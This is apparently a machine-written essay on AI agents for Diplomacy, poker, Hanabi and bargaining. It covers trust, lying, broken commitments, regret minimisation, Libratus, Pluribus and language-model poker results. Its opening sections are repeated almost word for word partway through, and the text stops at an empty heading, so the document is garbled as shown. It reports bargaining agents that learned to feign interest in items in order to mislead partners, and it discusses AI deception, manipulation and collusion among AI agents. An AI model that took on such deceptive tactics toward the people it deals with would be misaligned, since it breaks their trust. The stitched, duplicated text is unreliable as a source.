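# What AI systems for Diplomacy, poker, Hanabi and bargaining show about cooperating with people who cannot be trusted

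## The games and the problem of an untrusted partner

Most of the famous game-playing programs, such as those for chess, Go and poker, played only against opponents. A smaller line of research builds AI agents for games in which players need help from others who may lie, break a promise or misread a signal. The best known of these games is Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s. Seven players play the great powers of Europe before the First World War, fighting over a map of the continent and talking with each other before every turn.

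Suppose that in a game of Diplomacy, Austria has an army in Vienna and wants to take Bohemia, which a German army holds. All units have the same strength, so a lone attack would fail. Italy's player promises to support the attack with an army in neighboring Tyrolia, which would give up its own move to make the attack two against one. Austria believes this and sends away the unit guarding the city of Trieste. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and Italy has ordered its army into Trieste instead. The attack on Bohemia fails, and Italy occupies an Austrian home city. No referee will intervene, because under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players may say anything they like and even sign documents, but none of it binds them.

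These orders are invented, but such requests are common in Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same request, Austria asking Italy for support into Bohemia, to illustrate how its agent Cicero negotiates.

Italy is an untrusted partner here, meaning one whose help is useful but whose honesty, reliability or competence nobody can assume or enforce. Austria's plan could have failed for different reasons. Italy may have wanted Trieste all along, which is a conflict of interests. Or Italy's player may have meant the promise but dropped it when France made a better offer, which is poor follow-through. The two players may also have misunderstood each other. A support order has to name the exact move it supports. In the rulebook's example, an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia, but the army in Munich goes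 to Tyrolia instead, so the support has no effect even though both players meant well. Punishment may deter a rival but does little for a confused ally. Clearer language helps the ally without changing a rival's motives.

### Four games, sorted by what the players want

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In Texas hold'em, the usual form, each player holds two cards that the opponent cannot see, five shared cards are dealt face up in stages, and the players bet between the stages. A player facing a bet can match it, raise it, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the better hand wins. A player with a poor hand can therefore bluff, betting as if it were a good one. Poker can test whether an agent stays safe against somebody who wants it to lose, but it cannot test cooperation because the two players have nothing to gain together.

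Hanabi, by contrast, is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same score and differ only in what they know. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI and set out the rules. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a shared score of up to 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. A hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and a discard restores one. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and it scores zero if it loses all three.

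A Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints in a game, by Bard and colleagues' count, which is too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. Players therefore read meaning into the choice of hint. If a teammate points out your only red card while the red stack is still empty, you can guess that it is a red 1, since there was little other reason to mention it. Experienced groups turn such guesses into conventions, which are shared but arbitrary agreements about what a signal means. Hanabi thus involves misunderstanding without betrayal, because nobody profits from misleading a teammate and the rules require every hint to be true.

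Most dealings between people fall somewhere between these two games. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, point out that AI research concentrated on goals that are fully opposed or fully aligned, while many real problems require negotiation because the goals only partly agree. Games with partly shared goals are called mixed-motive games.

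Bargaining is the simplest example. In a task that Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) designed for *Deal or No Deal?*, two people divide a few books, hats and balls by typing messages to each other. Each has a private list of what the items are worth to them, and the whole pool is worth 10 points on each list. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. Ann values each ball at 3, the book at 1 and the hats at nothing. Ben values the book at 6, each hat at 2 and the balls at nothing. If Ann takes the balls and Ben takes the rest, she scores 9 and he scores 10. But because Ben cannot see Ann's list, she can pretend to want the hats, then offer to give them up in return for the book. If he agrees, she scores 10 and he scores 4. Lewis and colleagues saw their trained agents use this tactic of feigning interest in items that were worthless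 to them.

A player's fallback, meaning what they get without a deal, matters as much as their valuations, since nobody should accept a deal worth less. Here the fallback is zero, which puts pressure on both sides to agree, yet about one in five of the human pairs in the study failed to do so. The task doesn't test whether players keep their agreements. Both enter the agreed split at the end, and both score zero if the entries differ, so neither ever has a chance to gain by breaking the deal.

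In Diplomacy, that later moment comes every turn. The map has 34 supply centres, and each centre a player controls supports one army or fleet. Centres change hands after each autumn turn, and a player who reaches 18 wins outright, though few games end this way. In the league where Cicero played, games stopped after the in-game year 1908, and each player received a share of the score proportional to the square of their number of centres, so ten centres counted four times as much as five.

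Those shares always add up to the same total, so the seven players are competing for a fixed prize. Any two of them can still both gain at the expense of a third, which makes the relation between two neighbours mixed-motive. Players talk privately between turns, except in a version without messages, which they call "no-press" or "gunboat". Kramár and colleagues note that the two versions are otherwise identical, so comparing them can isolate what talking adds.

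Of the four games, Diplomacy is the closest to real dealings with strangers because it combines all the reasons for distrust. But it also permits lying, and Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), who recruited many Diplomacy players for *It Takes Two to Lie*, report that players take pride in their ability to lie and to catch lies. A betrayal in the game is therefore weak evidence of what the same person or program would do where the rules forbid betrayal.

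### Policies, equilibria and self-play

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, part of a poker policy might be to bluff one time in five with the worst possible hand. Many game agents learn their policies by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The program acts, receives a score, and shifts its probabilities towards the actions that led to good scores. In self-play, it plays against or alongside copies of itself, which provides millions of games without human players.

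Researchers often hope that self-play will reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays its part of any equilibrium is guaranteed a minimum average result, whatever the opponent does. If neither seat has an advantage, the agent cannot lose on average. Bakhtin and colleagues note that certain self-play algorithms provably reach an equilibrium in these games, given enough computing power.

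The guarantee does not hold for games with partners. Bard and colleagues describe a bad equilibrium of a team game in which nobody sends meaningful signals or pays attention to them. No player can do better by changing alone, because a signal is wasted if the others ignore it, and there is nothing to learn from meaningless signals. Good equilibria can also be incompatible with each other. One team may use a hint about colour to mean "play this" while another uses it to mean "keep this", and each does well until somebody changes teams. So an agent can learn to play perfectly with copies of itself and still be useless to a stranger. Bakhtin and colleagues saw this in Diplomacy without messages, where a self-play method that was superhuman in the two-player version did poorly in games with several humans because it had not learned what human allies expect.

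### Why a promise changes nothing by itself

The table shows the dilemma Austria and Italy face. Each can support the other's attack on a third power or attack the other instead. The numbers are supply centres won or lost, with Austria's first. A player who receives support takes one centre from the third power, and a player who attacks its neighbour takes one from that neighbour.

| | Italy supports | Italy attacks |
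|---|---|---|
| **Austria supports** | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| **Austria attacks** | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Italy supports, Austria gains 1 centre by supporting and 2 by attacking. If Italy attacks, Austria loses 1 by supporting and breaks even by attacking. Attacking is better either way, and the same holds for Italy. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to attack and gain nothing, although both would prefer to support each other and gain a centre each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) compares Diplomacy to a repeated version of it, in which players choose to cooperate or betray.

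The problem remains if the two players can talk before they move. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when they bind nobody and leave the payoffs in the table unchanged, and a promise in Diplomacy is a pure example. A player who intends to attack has every reason to promise support, so the promise alone should convince no one.

Repetition can sustain cooperation. Suppose that after each turn the same opportunity recurs with probability *p*, and that a betrayed player never helps the traitor again. Keeping faith is then worth 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, or 1/(1 − *p*), while betrayal brings 2 once and nothing after that. Keeping faith is at least as good as betrayal when *p* is at least one half. In the real game the stakes shift every turn, but the arithmetic explains why alliances are in most danger when players can see the end coming. In one game that Peskov and colleagues followed, a dominant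 Italy told each of its four remaining rivals that it would accept a draw. They believed it and expected the game to end in 1907. Italy attacked instead, and that year contained more lies than any other in the game.

Diplomacy players tell the truth most of the time. Peskov and colleagues had players label each message as they sent it, and senders marked 591 of the 13,132 messages in the main part of the data as lies, a little under 5%. Much of the talk is about things both sides want to get right, such as which army goes where. An ally who has heard twenty true statements is also easier to fool with a false one.

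### Lies, broken commitments and manipulation

How dishonest a player looks depends on what one counts as a lie. Peskov and colleagues gave their players a philosopher's definition of a lie as saying what you know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. The Diplomacy rulebook has an example. Russia's player tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. This blocks the German army in Berlin from moving into Prussia, so the fleet that was to replace it in Berlin cannot move either.

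A broken commitment is an action that contradicts what the player said they would do, whether or not they meant to deceive. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counts a commitment as broken if a player announces a move that is missing from their final orders. In the paper's example, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then gets worried about France and moves to Denmark without telling England. Germany did not lie when it agreed, but the paper still classifies this as deception because England may have planned around the promise. Carelessness seems to me the better word, though the damage to England is the same.

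## The games and the problem of an untrusted partner

Most of the famous game-playing programs, in chess, Go and poker, played only against opponents. A smaller line of research builds AI agents for games in which a player needs help from others who may lie, break a promise or misread a signal. The best known of these games is Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They fight over the continent and talk to one another before every turn.

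In one possible turn of Diplomacy, Austria has an army in Vienna and wants Bohemia, where a German army stands. All units have the same strength, so a lone attack would fail. Italy's player promises that the Italian army in neighboring Tyrolia will give up its own move to support the attack, making it two against one. Austria believes this and sends away the unit guarding Trieste, one of its home cities. The players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same moment, and Italy has ordered its army into Trieste. The attack on Bohemia fails and Italy occupies Trieste. Italy faces no penalty for breaking its promise, because under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players may say anything they like and even sign documents without being bound by them.

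This example is imaginary, but requests like it are common in Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same example, with Austria asking Italy for support into Bohemia, to illustrate how the agent Cicero negotiates.

In this example, Italy is an untrusted partner, meaning one whose help is useful but whose honesty, reliability or competence nobody can assume or enforce. Austria's plan could have failed for different reasons. Italy may have wanted Trieste all along, which is a conflict of interests. Or Italy's player may have meant the promise and then dropped it when France made a better offer, which is poor follow-through. The two players may also have misunderstood each other. A support order has to name the exact move it supports, and Renegade Game Studios gives the example of an army in Bohemia that supports a move from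 Munich to Silesia while the army in Munich goes to Tyrolia instead. The support then has no effect, even if both players meant well. These problems need different remedies, because punishment may deter a rival but does little for a confused ally, while clearer language helps the ally without changing the rival's motives.

### Four games, sorted by what the players want

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, because every chip one player wins comes from the other. In Texas hold'em, the usual form, each player holds two hidden cards, five shared cards appear on the table in stages, and the players bet between stages. A player facing a bet can match it, raise it, or fold and give up the pot, and the better hand wins if neither player folds. A player with a poor hand can bluff, betting as if it were good to make the opponent fold. Poker can test whether an agent stays safe against an opponent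 who wants it to lose, but not whether it can cooperate, because the two players have nothing to gain together.

Hanabi, by contrast, is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same score and differ only in what they know. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. Two to five players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a shared score of up to 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. A hint uses up one of eight shared tokens, and a discard restores one. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

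Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs. So players also infer meaning from a teammate's choice of hint. If a teammate points out your only red card while the red stack is still empty, you can guess that it is a red 1, since they had little other reason to mention it. Experienced groups turn such guesses into conventions, shared but arbitrary agreements about what a signal means. Hanabi therefore separates the problem of misunderstanding from that of betrayal, because nobody profits from harming the team and the rules require every hint to be true.

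Most dealings between people fall somewhere between these two games. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) point out in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* that AI research concentrated on fully competitive or fully aligned goals, while many real problems require negotiation because the goals only partly agree. Games in which the players' goals partly agree are called mixed-motive games.

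Bargaining is the simplest example. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), pairs of people divided a handful of books, hats and balls by typed messages. Each person had a private list of what the items were worth, and each list added up to 10 points for the whole pool. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls. To Ann, a ball is worth 3, the book 1 and a hat nothing. To Ben, the book is worth 6, a hat 2 and a ball nothing. If Ann takes the balls and Ben the rest, they score 9 and 10. But because Ben cannot see Ann's list, she can pretend to want the hats, then give them up in return for the book, which makes the score 10 to 4. Lewis and colleagues found their trained agents feigning interest in this way.

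A player's fallback, which is what they get without a deal, matters as much as their valuations, since nobody should accept a deal worse than that. Here the fallback is zero, which puts pressure on both sides to agree, yet about one in five human pairs failed to do so. The task doesn't test whether players keep a deal once they have made it. Both enter the agreed split at the end and score zero if their entries differ, so neither can gain by breaking the deal.

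In Diplomacy, that later moment comes every turn. The map contains 34 supply centres, and each centre a player controls maintains one army or fleet. Centres change hands after each autumn turn. A player who reaches 18 wins outright, but few games get that far. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero's games stopped after the year 1908 and that each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres held, so ten centres counted four times as much as five.

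Those shares always add up to the same total, so the seven players are competing for a fixed prize. Any two of them can still both gain at the expense of a third, which makes the relation between two neighbours mixed-motive. Players talk in private before each turn, except in a version without messages, which they call "no-press" or "gunboat". Kramár and colleagues note that the two versions are otherwise identical, so comparing them can isolate what talking adds.

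Of the four games, Diplomacy is the closest to real dealings with strangers because it combines all the reasons for distrust. But the game permits lying, and *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) notes that players in the community its participants came from take pride in their ability to lie and to catch lies. Betrayal in Diplomacy is therefore weak evidence of what the same person or program would do in a setting that forbids it.

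### Policies, equilibria and self-play

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, part of a poker policy might be to bluff one time in five with the worst possible hand. Many game agents learn their policies through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program acts, receives a score, and makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. In self-play, the program learns by playing against or alongside copies of itself, so it can play millions of games without human players.

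Researchers often hope to reach a Nash equilibrium through self-play. This is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays its part of any equilibrium is guaranteed a minimum average result whatever the opponent does, and if neither seat has an advantage, it will not lose on average. Bakhtin and colleagues note that certain self-play algorithms are sure to reach an equilibrium in such games, given enough computing power.

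The guarantee does not carry over to games with partners. Bard and colleagues describe a bad equilibrium of a team game in which nobody sends meaningful signals and nobody pays attention to any. No player can improve on this alone, because the others would ignore a meaningful signal and their own signals carry no information. Good equilibria can cause trouble too. One team may use a hint about colour to mean "play this" while another uses it to mean "keep this", and each does well until somebody changes teams. So an agent can learn to play perfectly with copies of itself and still be useless to a stranger. Bakhtin and colleagues saw something like this in Diplomacy without messages. A self-play method that was superhuman in the two-player version did poorly among several humans because its policy did not fit what human allies expect.

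### Why a promise changes nothing by itself

The table shows the dilemma Austria and Italy face. Each can either support the other's attack on a third power or attack the other. A player who receives support takes one supply centre from the third power, and a player who attacks takes one from the other player. The numbers show how many centres each player wins or loses, with Austria's first.

| | Italy supports | Italy attacks |
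|---|---|---|
| Austria supports | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| Austria attacks | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Italy supports Austria, Austria gains one centre by supporting Italy and two by attacking. If Italy attacks, Austria loses one centre by supporting and breaks even by attacking. Attacking is better either way, and the same holds for Italy. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to attack and gain nothing, although both would prefer to support each other and gain a centre each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) compares Diplomacy to a repeated version of it, in which players choose to cooperate or betray.

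Now suppose the two players can talk before they choose their moves. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that bind nobody and don't themselves change the payoffs. A promise in Diplomacy is a pure case, since it leaves every number in the table the same. A player who intends to attack has every reason to promise support, so the promise alone should convince no one.

Repetition can sustain cooperation. Suppose the same opportunity recurs after each turn with probability *p*, and a player who is betrayed once never helps the traitor again. If keeping faith brings 1 each turn, it is worth 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*). Betrayal brings 2 once and nothing after that. Keeping faith is at least as good as betrayal when 1/(1 − *p*) is at least 2, so *p* must be at least one half. In Diplomacy the stakes shift every turn, but the arithmetic explains why alliances are in most danger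 when the end is in sight. In one game that Peskov and colleagues followed, a dominant Italy told each of its four remaining rivals that it would accept a draw. They believed it and expected the game to end in 1907. Italy attacked instead, and that year contained more lies than any other in the game.

Diplomacy players usually do not lie. Peskov and colleagues had players label each message as they sent it, and senders marked 591 of the 13,132 messages in the main part of the data as lies, a little under 5%. Much of the talk concerns things both sides want to get right, such as which army goes where, and an ally who has heard many true statements is probably easier to fool with a later lie.

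### Lies, broken commitments and manipulation

How dishonest a player looks depends on what counts as a lie. The players in that study used a philosopher's definition, under which lying means saying what you know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. Renegade Game Studios prints an example. Russia's player tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. The German army in Berlin therefore can't move to Prussia, and the fleet that was to replace it can't move to Berlin.

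A broken commitment is an action that contradicts what the player said they would do, whether or not they meant to deceive. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) counts a commitment as broken if a player announces a move that is missing from their final orders. In its example, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark to hold off France and does not tell England. Germany may not have lied, but the paper still classes the case as deception because England may have planned around the promise. Carelessness would be a fairer word, though England is no better off for it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) draws a clearer distinction, requiring an honest commitment to be sincere when the player makes it and then to be kept. Germany may have met the first condition and failed only the second.

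Players can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose Austria tells Italy that it can leave Trieste empty this year because the two are at peace. Italy, whose army is about to march there, replies with a friendly question about Turkey. Italy has said nothing false, but Austria loses the city. Peskov and colleagues treat strategic omission as deception, and Wongkamjan and colleagues mention top players who deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue. Counting false statements would miss this kind of deception.

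Measuring persuasion requires a third record, of what the listener planned to do beforehand. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players to enter their planned orders before the talks began. If Germany planned to sail to the North Sea, England suggested Sweden, and Germany finally ordered a move to Sweden, then England persuaded Germany. The measure records the change of plan but not how England brought it about. The persuasion was honest if England gave true reasons that Germany could check against the map. This matches what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rational persuasion, which uses honest, rational arguments and leaves people truly endorsing their new beliefs.

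Manipulation means changing what people believe or do by misleading them or bypassing their judgement, with or without a false statement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats deception as one special case of it. In one of the games that Peskov and colleagues collected, Germany won Austria's trust with a made-up story about having been a Boy Scout in Maine. The story made Austria like the person telling it, though it had nothing to do with any army. Other cases are harder to classify. Italy persuaded England to betray Germany by warning that England must act now or have nowhere left to expand, and later attacked England too. The warning may have been sound advice, since supply centres do run out. If anything was wrong with it, it was that Italy left out its own plans.

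Lying is also harder to define for a machine, because the usual definition depends on what the speaker knows and intends. Park and colleagues define deception by its effects, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, so they can judge a program without settling whether it has beliefs. Their definition also covers a poker program's bluffs, which all the players have agreed to accept. Cicero writes its messages from a stored set of planned moves, so Wongkamjan and colleagues could instead log those plans and compare them with the orders it finally gave.

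## Poker: safe play without trust

A poker agent can play well without deciding whether to trust anyone, because an equilibrium policy in a balanced two-player zero-sum game does not lose on average against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if you choose each throw with probability one third, even an opponent who knows your exact policy can only break even on average.

In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player only breaks even on average, even against somebody who always throws rock. In poker, an equilibrium player can expect to win money from weak opponents, because many actions, such as calling a large bet with a hopeless hand, lose money against an equilibrium policy. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that the agent therefore profits from its opponents' mistakes without having to look for them. A player could earn more by targeting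 mistakes, for example by always throwing paper against the rock player, but the opponent could then switch to scissors. Human players do target such weaknesses, which *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, lists as a difference between them and the standard poker algorithms.

### Learning from regret

Two-player no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Programs approximate its equilibrium with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. A program using this method plays against itself, at first choosing its moves at random.

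After each hand, the program calculates what every available action would have earned at each decision, which it can do because it has access to both players' policies. Suppose it faced a bet and gave folding, calling and raising a probability of one third each, and that these actions were worth 0, 60 and 90 chips. Its policy then earned 50 chips on average. The regret for an action is its value minus that average, so the regrets are −50 for folding, +10 for calling and +40 for raising.

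The program adds these numbers to the regrets from earlier hands, then chooses each action with probability proportional to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero. If this was the first hand, it will now call with probability 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, and raise with probability 80%. If no action has a positive total, it chooses each with equal probability. The full method also weights each regret by how likely chance and the opponent were to bring about that situation.

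The latest policy may still be bad. In rock-paper-scissors, if a program throws too much rock, its copy learns to throw paper, then the program learns to throw scissors, and the cycle continues. The useful result is the average policy over all rounds. Suppose that each player could have earned at most a small amount ε more per round by sticking to any single policy, and that player one earned an average of *v* per round. Then no policy earns her more than *v* + ε against her opponent's average policy. Because the game is zero-sum, no opponent can push her below *v* − ε if she plays her own average policy. So when both play their averages, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that ε shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound.

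### How often to bluff

A policy learned this way includes bluffs, and a simplified hand shows how many. It is the last betting round, the pot holds *P* chips, and a player bets *B*. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or nothing, and the opponent's hand beats only a bluff. Calling wins *P* + *B* if the bet is a bluff and loses *B* if it isn't. If a share *q* of the bets are bluffs, the caller breaks even when *q*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *q*)*B*, which gives

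*q* = *B*/(*P* + 2*B*).

With a pot of 100 and a bet of 100, the share of bets that should be bluffs is 100/300, or one in three. A bet of 200 raises the share to 200/500, or 40%, because the caller must risk more to win the same pot. If the bettor bluffs less often than this, the opponent can save money by always folding, and if the bettor bluffs more often, the opponent can profit by always calling.

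The player facing the bet must also balance calling and folding. A bluff wins *P* if that player folds and loses *B* if they call, so it breaks even when they call with probability *P*/(*P* + *B*). This is one half for the bet of 100 and one third for the bet of 200.

A bluff is meant to mislead, but both players have accepted a game that allows it, and neither has promised anything about their cards. An ally's promise, however, is meant to be relied on. Suppose that in Diplomacy, Italy treated its offers of support to Austria as a poker player treats bets, breaking just enough of them that Austria did equally well by believing them or ignoring them. Austria would then gain nothing from the alliance. Each broken offer would also be an ordinary deception, since Italy asked for trust while planning to abuse it.

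### Libratus against four professionals

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University tested this approach against people with a program named Libratus. In January 2017, four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days for a prize pool of $200,000. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports that Libratus beat each of the four individually and won overall by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the win rate of strong professionals at around 5 big blinds per hundred hands.

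Before the match, Libratus used regret minimisation to compute a rough policy, the "blueprint", for a simplified game that grouped similar hands and similar bets, such as $100 and $101. From the third of the four betting rounds onwards, it computed a finer policy for the hand in progress, designed so that the opponent would do about as well as against the blueprint, or worse, whatever cards they held. Overnight it computed responses to bet sizes that the professionals had favoured and the blueprint lacked. It used its opponents' play mainly to find gaps in its own policy and made little attempt to exploit their habits.

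Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, quote an interview in which Brown recalls the match. Each evening the professionals received a record of every hand Libratus had held, including those normally kept hidden, and they still lost. The size of its bets troubled them most. People usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Professionals with the second-best possible hand sat for five minutes wondering whether to call. In the simplified hand above, a bet of 10,000 into a pot of 200 can be a bluff 49.5% of the time, so the caller risks 10,000 at nearly even odds. Brown says that such bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

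### Six players and no guarantee

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player hold'em. It too learned by self-play without human data, in eight days on a single server, at a cost of about $144 in rented computing. During a hand, it looked ahead to a limited depth and assumed that each player might then follow the blueprint or one of three versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising, so predictable plans scored badly. Before acting, it also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets would not reveal its cards.

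One copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against thirteen professionals, five at a time, and won an average of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands (standard error 2.5). Two other professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies and lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per hundred hands (standard error 1.5). Brown and Sandholm adjusted both figures to reduce the effect of luck. Both margins are about two standard errors from zero, which is good evidence that Pluribus was the stronger player, but much weaker than the evidence from the Libratus match.

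Pluribus had no guarantee of safe play. Brown and Sandholm show why with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players choose spots on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. With three players, equal spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space them equally. If each player follows a different equilibrium, their combined choices may not form one. For example, on a clock face, if Ann picks 12 and expects the others at 4 and 8, Ben picks 1 and expects 5 and 9, and Carl picks 2 and expects 6 and 10, all three end up side by side.

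The step in the earlier proof that relied on the game being zero-sum also fails with more than two players. In a two-player game, you gain whatever your opponent loses, but with three players it may go to the third player, so one opponent's blunder or sacrifice can leave you worse off. Regret minimisation still ensures that the program does about as well over its training rounds as the best single policy would have done in hindsight, but the average policy need not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for the practical goal of consistently beating strong humans.

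### Did Pluribus win because poker has little cooperation?

In a note to the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play may have been enough for six-player poker because the game gives players few opportunities to cooperate. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) had already given reasons to think so. Poker players often fold early until only two remain, which makes the hand much like two-player poker, whereas two-player situations are rare in Diplomacy. Poker's rules also strictly prohibit collusion.

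The results of self-play in poker and Diplomacy fit this explanation. Self-play worked in two-player poker, six-player poker and two-player Diplomacy but did poorly in Diplomacy with several humans, so the number of players can't fully explain the poor results. Regret minimisation doesn't explain them either, because Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, combined it with human data and reached the top 2% of players on a Diplomacy website. The comparison is rough because the games differ in other ways, such as Diplomacy's simultaneous moves.

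Players can gain a lot by cooperating in poker with several players, which is why the rules have to forbid it. Suppose a player bets 100 chips into a pot of 100, holding either a pair of aces or a bluff. Four aces can form six pairs, so the bettor balances them with three bluffing hands, and a caller breaks even on average. Now a third player, who has folded, secretly tells the caller that one of the folded cards was an ace. Only three pairs of aces remain possible, so half of the bets are bluffs and calling earns 50 chips on average. The two partners can share that profit, which comes from the bettor.

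This kind of collusion can last without outside enforcement. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), which defines collusion among AI agents as undesired cooperation, notes that it can be an equilibrium when self-interested players meet repeatedly.

The Pluribus experiments left little room for collusion. The professionals knew each other only by aliases and earned money for their own results. When five copies of Pluribus played one human, the copies had no information about who their opponents were and did not adapt to them, so they could not deliberately collude against the human. Pluribus has not been tested against two partners who share their cards.

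### Language models at the table

Language models play poker much less well than they discuss it. Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker-training company GTO Wizard, had 14 models play 5,000 two-player hands each against the company's own near-equilibrium program. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136 big blinds per hundred hands, about twice what it would have lost by folding every time. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16. Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, lost a similar 19.4 to the same program.

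Some of the remaining errors are basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit. It also varied its play too little. When an opponent opened the betting, the model raised again only with its best hands, so an attentive opponent could tell it had one and fold.

The benchmark doesn't fully measure the harm of that last mistake. GTO Wizard's program plays the same way against everyone, so it doesn't adapt to exploit predictable players. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock breaks even against an opponent who mixes all three throws equally. The models' losses therefore come from actions that are bad in themselves, and an opponent who adapted to them could probably win more. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) likewise describes models that comment on poker fluently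 and accurately but fail to choose their actions in the right proportions.

Written advice helps models a good deal. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a program that reads the state of the hand, picks the relevant rules from a library written by human experts, and limits the model to reasonable actions. The models needed no extra training. Their results against GTO Wizard's program, in big blinds per hundred hands, were as follows.

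| Model | Unaided | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |

These models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may well play better.

A better score would still be weak evidence of how a model treats a partner, because poker rewards an agent for being hard to exploit but does not test whether it keeps promises or finds joint gains. In the dilemma between Austria and Italy, always attacking is the hardest policy to exploit, but two agents that followed it would never gain from supporting each other.

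## Predicting what a partner will really do

Austria can gain from an alliance with Italy only by taking a risk, so it needs a good estimate of what Italy will do. An agent trained only by self-play learns to predict copies of itself, and people may play quite differently. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured this difference with DORA, an agent that learned the version of Diplomacy without messages and never saw a human game.

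In the two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top players from the website webDiplomacy, who could practise against it first. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% of the score as France, the harder side. In the seven-player game, an equal share of the score is 14.3%. One DORA scored 11% among six copies of SearchBot, Gray and colleagues' agent combining regret minimisation with human data. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Each program scored below an equal share when outnumbered, so neither was simply stronger.

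DORA did badly even with another DORA. The researchers repeated the training with a different random seed and placed one agent from each run among six from the other, a test called cross-play. The lone agents scored 7.5% and 3.2%. Part of the reason is that a support order must match the supported move exactly. If two allies want to attack a third player, either can move while the other supports, but both must expect the same arrangement. Nothing in self-play favours the arrangements that people use. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared DORA's most likely order for each unit with the human player's order and found that they matched only 29.1% of the time.

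### Copying people, or assuming they play well

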